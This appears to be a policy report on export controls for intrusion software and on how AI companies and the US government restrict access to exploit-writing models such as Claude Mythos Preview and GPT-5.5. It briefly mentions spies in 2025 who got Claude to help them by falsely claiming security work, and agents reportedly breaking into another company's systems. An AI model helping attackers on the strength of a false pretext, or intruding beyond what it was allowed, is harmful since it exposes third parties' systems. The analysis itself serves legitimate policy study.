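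Many of the almost 300 comments said that the wording covered far more than spyware. Defensive programs may also communicate with intrusion software, for example when they are used to study an infected machine. Researchers worried even more about the control on technology. They could have sent a finished exploit abroad without a licence, but might have needed one to explain how they had built it. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product would have had to ask the US government for permission before fully explaining it to the company. Meanwhile, anyone else who knew of the flaw could have kept exploiting it.

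Some critics wanted the controls narrowed rather than dropped. In joint comments that July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil society groups argued that Commerce could write a rule that covered surveillance products but spared research and testing tools (EFF, 2015).

Japan had already adopted the entry, and an incident there suggested that the fears were reasonable. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrated new flaws in phones so that the makers could fix them. It did so because moving the submissions across borders was legally difficult.

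The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned its draft, and American officials went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members published three changes, which the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes. The phrase "command and control" replaced vaguer wording about operation and communication. A new note exempted software that only installs ordinary updates with the owner's permission. The third change removed "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology.

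Both exemptions apply only when the information goes to people responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the incident, and only for that purpose. A researcher who privately swaps exploit-writing techniques with a friend in another country is therefore not covered, unless the work counts as research intended for publication. But the Texan can now write to the German company. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) lists sharing vulnerabilities across borders among the activities that critics say these controls hinder, a criticism that fits the 2013 text much better than the present one.

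### Who may buy under the American rule

The United States adopted the entry in October 2021, about seven years after the EU. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised it that May in *Information Security Controls* (2022). A June 2026 copy of the software entry, 4D004, in Base's *ECCN 4D004* has the same wording as in 2021.

Exporting a controlled tool requires a licence for every destination except Canada, but a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) removes this requirement for most sales. ACE sorts buyers by type and country. The table simplifies the version of ACE in force in August 2026, from eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, and gives example countries for each group.

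| Buyer | Most countries, including nearly all of the EU | Israel, Taiwan | China | Iran, Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, bank, insurer or subsidiary of a US company | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Other private buyer | No licence | No licence | Licence, except for disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident | Licence |
| Government body | No licence | Licence, with narrow exceptions for incident response and criminal investigations | Licence | Licence |

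The term "government body" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, such as a consultant to a Chinese ministry. Since 2022 it has excluded hospitals, so a state-owned hospital in China can buy a controlled tool on the same terms as a private hospital.

ACE also covers most deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A Chinese engineer at an American security firm can usually work on the source code without a licence, but an Iranian engineer cannot.

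Whoever the buyer is, the seller loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. The owner's permission is also the central test in computer crime law, but the export rule depends on what the seller knew or had reason to know on the day of the sale. An honest seller therefore stays within the rules if the customer lies convincingly, as the spies who misused Claude did in 2025.

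BIS expected about 170 extra licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 in total. The estimate covers half an hour of form-filling per application but excludes legal fees for working out whether a company needs to apply.

Law firms differed on how widely the rule would affect companies. Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* predicted an impact on the entire cyber security sector, including companies whose activities the rule does not restrict. Goodwin (2021) emphasised the exclusions and expected no effect on exports of products such as hypervisors. Both can be right, since a company that needs no licence may still spend a good deal on advice to confirm this.

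### The European regulation

EU Regulation 2021/821 has applied since September 2021. Its main list, Annex I, repeats the Wassenaar entries under the same numbers. According to Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, the European Commission amended the list on 8 September 2025 to adopt recent decisions by Wassenaar and three similar groups and add controls on emerging technologies.

Article 5 of the regulation also gives national authorities a power that the Wassenaar list lacks. They can require a licence for a "cyber-surveillance item" that is not on any control list if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters must tell the authority if their own checks reveal such a use. The article covers only products specially designed to watch people covertly through their data, so a scanner that looks for flaws in hospital servers would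 probably fall outside it, regardless of who bought it.

EU law restricts exports from the Union, so it does not restrict a European hospital group from buying the example scanner from America. The regulation would become relevant if the group copied the software to a clinic it runs in Turkey, because the group would then be an exporter itself. Few hospital IT departments are likely to expect this.

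### Classifying the example scanner

Under US rules, how the firm delivers the product may determine whether its five stages need to be examined at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that running a testing tool from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is overseas, and that the regulations do not control services. If the firm keeps the scanner on its own machines and sends the hospital group only the results, no controlled software has left the country. If the firm installs the scanner inside the hospital's network, that is an export, and the stages matter.

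These controls do not apply to stages 1 to 3. Under the guidance, uncontrolled tools include port scanners and vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them and extracting data.

Stage 4 can change the answer, because the entry covers software for the "generation" of intrusion software, and an agent that writes exploits generates them. But the exploits must themselves meet the definition of intrusion software. Logging in with a factory-set password defeats none of the listed protections. Making a booking website output its database usually doesn't either, even if the tool obtains every patient's record. An exploit that breaks out of a browser's sandbox and runs its own code clearly qualifies. So a scanner built to find weak passwords and careless web pages could write working attacks and remain uncontrolled, while one built to attack browsers and operating systems would fall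 under 4D004.

The exploit from stage 4 needs no licence in either case, because the guidance explicitly states that the entries do not cover exploits, including unpublished ones. The report from stage 5 could contain controlled technology if it explains how the exploit works, but the disclosure exemption applies because hospital administrators are responsible for fixing their own systems.

A commercial scanner will almost certainly encrypt its traffic, and it may crack passwords. Either function can also put it under 5D002, the much older entry for encryption software, which takes precedence where it overlaps with the intrusion software controls. The firm would then rely on a different licence exception, ENC, and submit the product to Commerce for classification. At first ENC did not bar sales to buyers who intended to break into computer systems. BIS closed this potential loophole in May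 2022 by copying the restriction from ACE (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*).

These rules would not stop the sale. The hospital group is a favoured buyer under 4D004, and a European hospital is among the least restricted customers under 5D002. The firm would probably need a licence to sell to police in the Gulf, however.

### Is a general-purpose model "specially designed"?

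The example scanner's scaffold is easy to classify because the firm built it to find flaws and write exploits. The language model underneath is harder to classify because the entry applies only to software "specially designed" or modified for the purpose. American rules define "specially designed" in two steps.

The first step is to determine whether development gave the software properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. The regulation gives the example of a garage door opener. Someone could use one to set off an explosive charge, but it is not specially designed for that, partly because its range is short and its signal crude. Happe and colleagues note that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for cyber security, which supports treating it like the door opener. The comparison fits less well, however, because the best models are now extremely good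 at writing exploits, while a door opener works poorly as a detonator.

The second step releases software from control if it was developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind. The developer must be able to show this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes or marketing plans. The developer of a general-purpose model could probably do so. It would have more trouble if its files described training the model to write exploits, or if it had adapted a version of the model for attacks, because the entry also covers "modified" software.

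The entry probably covers a version of a model tuned for writing exploits, but not a general model. BIS's guidance, written in February 2022 before ChatGPT was released, does not discuss language models. Neither Wassenaar nor the EU regulation defines "specially designed", so German and American licensing officers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

A deeper difficulty, according to Happe and colleagues, is that the actions of an older testing tool can be listed in advance, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes. The American guidance distinguishes a scanner that finds flaws from a tool that exploits them. In older products these are separate programs, but an LLM-based scanner may do either job depending on the wording of its instructions. The firm could sell a version with stage 4 removed, and a customer could still ask the model to write the exploit. Because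 the test mainly concerns what the developer built, that version would probably remain uncontrolled.

### Tools that anyone can download

American export rules do not apply to published software. The Wassenaar and EU control lists have a broadly similar exemption for software in the public domain. A firm may therefore need a licence to sell an exploit-writing agent to a foreign ministry, but a programmer does not need one to post the same agent on a public website, even though people anywhere, including Iran, could download it.

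There are good reasons to exempt published software from export controls. Once software is public, a licence requirement would mostly burden people who obey the law, and in the United States it would also raise free speech objections. But the exemption covers much of what attackers use, including the open-source testing tools used in the 2025 espionage campaign that involved Claude. A model's weights are generally exempt too if the developer has published them.

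### What earlier controls achieved

The exemption for published software owes much to an earlier fight over encryption. Until 1996 the United States listed strong encryption as a munition, and companies sold weakened versions abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, spent eight days breaking a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser, using idle computers. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had already spread abroad, and MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer.

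Richman (2026), in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, recalls the lawsuit that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, brought against the US government with a junior lawyer and the young EFF. Federal judges held that source code was protected speech, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government substantially relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000, but many browsers and websites still supported the weak export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force them to use those keys and then read the traffic.

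Encryption is a strong example for people who think export controls on software are futile. The knowledge was public, foreigners could write the same programs, and the controls made American products less safe. But the controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by several years, which is roughly what the intelligence agencies wanted.

Spyware is a better test of the 2013 export control because spyware makers are easier to find. They need staff, contracts and bank accounts, and their customers need a steady supply of new exploits as phone makers fix the flaws that old ones used. A government can interrupt that supply by withholding a licence.

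In July 2015 somebody stole and published internal files from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. The files showed that it had dealt with governments including those of Sudan and Ethiopia. In 2016 Italy revoked the company's general export licence, so it had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. Its business declined, and it was sold in 2019. In October 2025 the security firm Kaspersky reported that, while investigating attacks on targets in Russia, it had found spyware made by Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs.

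German prosecutors were investigating FinFisher when the company became insolvent in 2022. In 2023 they charged four former executives with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The case is the clearest sign that the controls can hurt a seller, though the charges came years after the alleged sale.

Israel shows what a licensing system does when the government wants the exports. Its defence ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to states that used it against journalists. It reportedly blocked a sale to Ukraine, for fear of offending Russia. In November 2021, shortly after Washington blacklisted NSO, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. A licence gives a state the means to refuse, and the state then uses it for its own purposes, of which human rights may be one. (The Pall Mall Process, which Britain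 and France began in 2024, seeks common standards for this trade.)

Nobody knows how many sales the controls prevented, because governments rarely publish refusals and a company that expects to be refused may never apply. The known cases suggest that controls can slow or ruin a seller, especially after a leak or scandal has embarrassed its government, but do not remove the demand for intrusion software.

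AI hacking tools resemble encryption in some respects and spyware in others. A free scaffold running on a downloaded model has no seller for a government to pressure, whereas the seller of a hosted frontier model can cut off a customer within minutes. Yet Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, consider frontier models hard to control through export law. A recent example is the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

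## Project Glasswing and access decided by companies

About two months before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic restricted a model on its own initiative. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme, which was open to anyone who could show they were a genuine defender. In both cases a private company decided who could use some of the strongest hacking tools then available.

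### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. After the credits, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

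Members were to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic had already done some of this itself. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. For flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

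In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. The company replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

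Europeans had the opposite complaint, and euro-area finance ministers met to discuss their governments' lack of access, The Next Web reported. OpenAI offered the European Commission its own model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, a privacy association, covered both). Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

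On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few hospital groups are large enough for an attack to affect that many people, but the companies that make their software may be.

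Companies in China and Russia could not join. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that this exclusion predates the model. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it also barred companies with majority owners there, wherever they operate. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software, and often live on the rewards (bug bounties), did not get access either.

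### How good the model was

The strongest early evidence from outside the company is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

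Nobody was defending that network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, finishing the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public on 23 April, also finished the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, a research group, sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores and uneventful launch as signs that Anthropic had exaggerated. The gap between the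 two models was wider on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test. In a US government evaluation that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 21.4.

### What changed at the firms that had it

Because Anthropic left some firms out, it was possible to estimate the model's effect on those that had access. Most published vulnerabilities receive a number in an international register called CVE, which lists the date, the product's maker and often the finder. Mosk, who works at Queen Mary University of London, took all 176,384 CVE entries from January 2024 to October 2026, added 720 vulnerabilities that appeared only in China's national database, and matched them to the firms whose products had the flaws. He then compared 13 Glasswing members (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six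 months after.

His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the growth in one group's disclosures from the growth in the other's, so anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. This works only if disclosures in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

Chinese firms suit the comparison because they could never gain access, and many of them also make phones, routers and network equipment. Any Western firm might have gained access partway through, since Anthropic did not publish the names of the 150 organisations it added in June. For this reason, Mosk ended his second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms, in May.

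Glasswing members publish far more flaws than most Chinese firms, so Mosk compared proportional growth using log(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month. This figure rose by 0.784 more for Glasswing members than for Chinese firms. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.2, members' disclosures more than doubled, adding about 36 per firm each month to a previous average of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis with the launch dated a year earlier.

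The rise was only about 40 per cent relative to the 26 other large firms, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Timing probably explains some of the difference, because the rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest in April and May and grew later. Still, the finding that disclosures doubled depends on the comparison with Chinese firms.

The most direct sign that the model helped is that the flaws members credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for Anthropic or another member, but others probably had only public models, so the doubling doesn't reliably measure what Mythos Preview found.

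Mosk also stresses that he can count only disclosed flaws. A firm that publishes 60 flaws in a month instead of 30 may have found more, checked them faster or become more willing to publish, and nobody knows how many remain in the product. He does have evidence against the explanation that the firms were clearing a backlog of old reports, which would have lengthened the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. That time fell from 75 days to 22.

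Anthropic's choice of firms also limits what the result shows. It picked mostly rich companies with large security teams and widely used software, and a small software maker might do much less with the same model. Firms that had just joined a well-publicised security drive may also have put more people on the work, and the data can't separate the effect of the extra staff from that of the model. The Chinese firms were smaller, had weaker AI models of their own and followed stricter disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that China had tightened those rules around the launch. His estimate compares Mythos Preview with other AI tools rather than with no AI.

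### Fixes, outside researchers and attackers

Finding more flaws is of little use if nobody can fix them, so Mosk checked whether Glasswing members had become slower at fixing flaws. He used flaws reported to members and other firms by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. The members did not become slower, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors, which package other people's fixes for their users, were as quick as before.

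Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and published yet, and there may be many. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. His data also end when the maker releases the fix. A hospital that doesn't install the fix is no safer, and arguably worse off because the flaw is now public.

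Glasswing also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing member. Those who had worked only on members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code after the launch than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, and were just as likely to report something in any given month. They seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview.

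The loss was small, about one flaw per person every two years among those who had worked mainly on members' code. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Credits also don't measure income, so Mosk cannot tell whether the researchers who moved earned less.

Mosk's figures on attacks are the easiest to misread, because the share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall without the number falling. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of Glasswing members' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, though Mosk could test this properly only against the large non-Chinese firms. If attackers use 5 of 400 published flaws, and software makers then publish 400 more that nobody attacks, the share halves but the number is still 5.

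Publishing many more flaws does not seem to have helped attackers in the first few months, though that was a reasonable fear. It is much less clear that Glasswing prevented any attacks. Exploitation is rare, so although Mosk can rule out a doubling, he cannot rule out a moderate change in either direction, and he calls the fall in the share "suggestive". Before the launch, attackers had also already developed most of the zero-days they used in this period, so any prevention should show up later.

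### How the companies check people

OpenAI began its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted objective tests, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

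The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives access to several of OpenAI's general models, which then refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware, less often. Daybreak Red adds special cyber models and covers authorised attacks, but only companies and other organisations can apply. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates an earlier version of these levels with a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw for an ordinary user but wrote one for a vetted user. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run the exploit against a live target.

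Anthropic has since moved towards a similar system. On 6 October it began transferring Glasswing's members to the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which accepts applications. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), OpenAI's overview of Daybreak and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; defensive work only | Identity check, paid account and physical security key; Daybreak Blue only |
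| Organisations | Business registration details and a promise to follow security rules | Business check through Persona, a verification company, then OpenAI's own review |
| Evidence of purpose | A description of the work; for attack testing, also proof such as accreditation, certificates or past reports | A description of the work; separate approval for attack testing |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government's help for tests of the most critical systems | OpenAI |
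| Use in products for customers | Separate approval for each product | Only through a partner programme |

Both companies can check an applicant's identity more reliably than their purpose, because the evidence of purpose comes mostly from the applicant's own description. Anthropic's demand for a professional record would have been an obstacle to the spies of 2025, who only had to tell Claude that they worked for a security firm. It would be less effective against a dishonest employee of a real security firm. Both companies therefore monitor use after approval, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data.

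The example scanner would have trouble with either set of rules because its maker sells it to others. Anthropic accepts applications for products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but only for defensive work. It puts exploit development (stage 4) in a higher tier. The maker could instead apply to run the scanner as a service, with its own staff reviewing everything before the hospital group sees it. OpenAI bars customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak access. Since August, however, it has let approved security companies build its models into their products if they keep control of the model themselves (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

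### Whether any law was involved

Neither company cites a law requiring it to withhold a model or vet its users, and no US agency appears to have had the power to approve their lists of users. Officials still had influence. The White House's objection in April had no obvious legal force, but Anthropic expanded access only after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. On the day of the expansion, President Trump signed an order that deals with the government's role in selecting trusted partners.

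A rejected applicant has no obvious regulator to appeal to. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. These terms are common for commercial software, but they matter more here because access may determine whether a company finds the flaws in its own code before an attacker does.

### Was it right to restrict access?

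Supporters of restricted access mainly want to give defenders time, because defenders take longer to fix a flaw than attackers take to use it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Makers of important software could use that time to fix flaws before attackers use them, and Mosk's results suggest that members found many serious flaws that attackers weren't using.

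CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that this kind of restraint lasts only until someone else builds the same thing, and that open-weight developers will do so. The lead was short. GPT-5.5 matched one of the first test results within weeks, and OpenAI's Astra was far ahead by September. A few months can still be valuable if software makers use them to fix flaws, but most of the 10,000 flaws were still unpublished when Anthropic reported them in May.

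The most common objection is that the AI companies were choosing commercial winners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and points out that the companies profit from the tools they ration. The objection is weaker for Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, since a fix to their software protects everyone who installs it, but stronger for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that did not get the model. Smaller defenders may need money as much as permission. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

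Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, even though Mosk found that they carried on working elsewhere. They can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and for Daybreak Blue, but both companies normally reserve the most permissive access for organisations. A skilled exploit writer who works alone may therefore not qualify for it. The companies would probably argue that an organisation has more to lose and is easier to hold responsible. That is true of an established testing firm but much less true of a small, new one, and Anthropic will consider a firm with a year-old registration, two certified testers and some past work.

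Project Glasswing excludes Chinese firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Attackers hijack these companies' routers in large numbers and combine them into networks for further attacks, so leaving flaws in them is bad for everyone connected to the internet. But giving the companies Mythos Preview could also help the Chinese state, since Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Outside researchers can find some of the flaws instead. Mosk found that researchers who had worked on Glasswing members' code reported more flaws in Chinese products after the launch, although few people were involved.

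OpenAI's wider access reduces favouritism, but it also gives more users permissive models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the company accepts the added risk of misuse because it thinks defenders need the tools. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. In October, Anthropic was still judging most applications itself and aimed to answer the simplest within two days.

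## The US order of June 2026 on testing models before release

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 lets the US government help decide which organisations get a powerful hacking model first, a decision AI companies had largely made by themselves. A developer may, but need not, show such a model to the government before releasing it to anyone else. If it does, officials help choose the early users. Most of the working rules are in a separate document, the framework, which the White House finished by 1 August and did not publish.

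### Earlier testing and a rejected draft

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. The requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers could easily work out whether a model exceeded that threshold, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

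Testing continued under agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Particle News' *US will test frontier AI before release as security reviews expand* adds that CAISI had renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would test models with their guardrails removed. Testers want such versions because they can't tell whether a model is able to attack a system if it refuses to try.

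In May the administration drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The administration abandoned the draft, and the order that Trump signed allows 30. The other notable change BGR found was that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary, whose department was already testing models, to the list of officials to consult.

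Ninety days is a long time in this business. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### What section 3 provides

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

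The Director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting CISA and White House advisers. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The second reading fits better with the rest of the section, which lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but wrote mediocre exploits would not reach it.

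The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
3. work with the government to choose those trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early.

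Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply with the text of the order.

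The order calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and how the government uses the model, but leaves them to the framework. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a developer could learn only from those rules whether the agency may spend the month using the model to look for vulnerabilities to exploit.

A final clause states that section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a security firm that officials keep off a partner list could not sue under it.

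Section 3 doesn't specify what officials should do when a test goes badly. It sets no pass mark and gives them no power to delay a release. If the NSA concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell, the order would let the agency share that assessment with the developer and try to persuade the developer not to sell the model.

### GPT-5.6, before there was a framework

OpenAI went through a version of this process while officials were still writing the rules. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to The Information. Two White House offices made the request, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first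 time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Approving a company's customers one by one would come close to the licensing that section 3 disclaims, while being told who they are would not.

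In the same announcement in which it complied, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. It complied because it believed this was the surest way to a broad release, which followed on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model "cleared for release" through a government access process.

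The public waited 13 days, far less than the 30 days or more that the order would allow, or than under Anthropic's own restriction on Mythos Preview. Forlini reports that Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. These cases suggest that the review can be quick, but the government did not publish what it tested or found, so there is little basis for judging how careful the review is.

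### The framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it.

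Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The table compares the order with their descriptions in Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026).

| | Section 3 of the order | The framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above the NSA's classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
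| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
| Stage of development | Developers can ask about a model they are still building | Companies should submit models as close to release as possible |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides on the threshold | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
| Developer's own staff | No mention | Limited access during the review, with secure storage and detailed logs |
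| Trusted partners | Government and developer choose together | Not known, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Other reporters confirmed the exclusion of open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, mentions only open models from American companies. Section 3 does not require the exception. An open-weight model that crossed the NSA's threshold would be a covered frontier model under the order but would fall outside the framework that officials built to carry it out.

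The definition of a covered model appears to be the vaguest part of the order, though it is the part companies most need. One of Axios' sources summed it up as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". Ramkumar's sources expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought it might not cover Meta and SpaceX. Companies may only need the loose definition to decide when to approach the government, after which the NSA applies its precise threshold. But a developer near that threshold would still have to volunteer for the process to find out whether it applied to them.

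*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) discusses the limit on staff access. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and most proposals for regulation have ignored this. The framework seems to restrict such use for up to a month. But companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, so their staff and agents may already have been using them for much longer. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Axios reported that the framework also lacks a procedure for publicly reporting harm that a model does before its release.

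### The September accord

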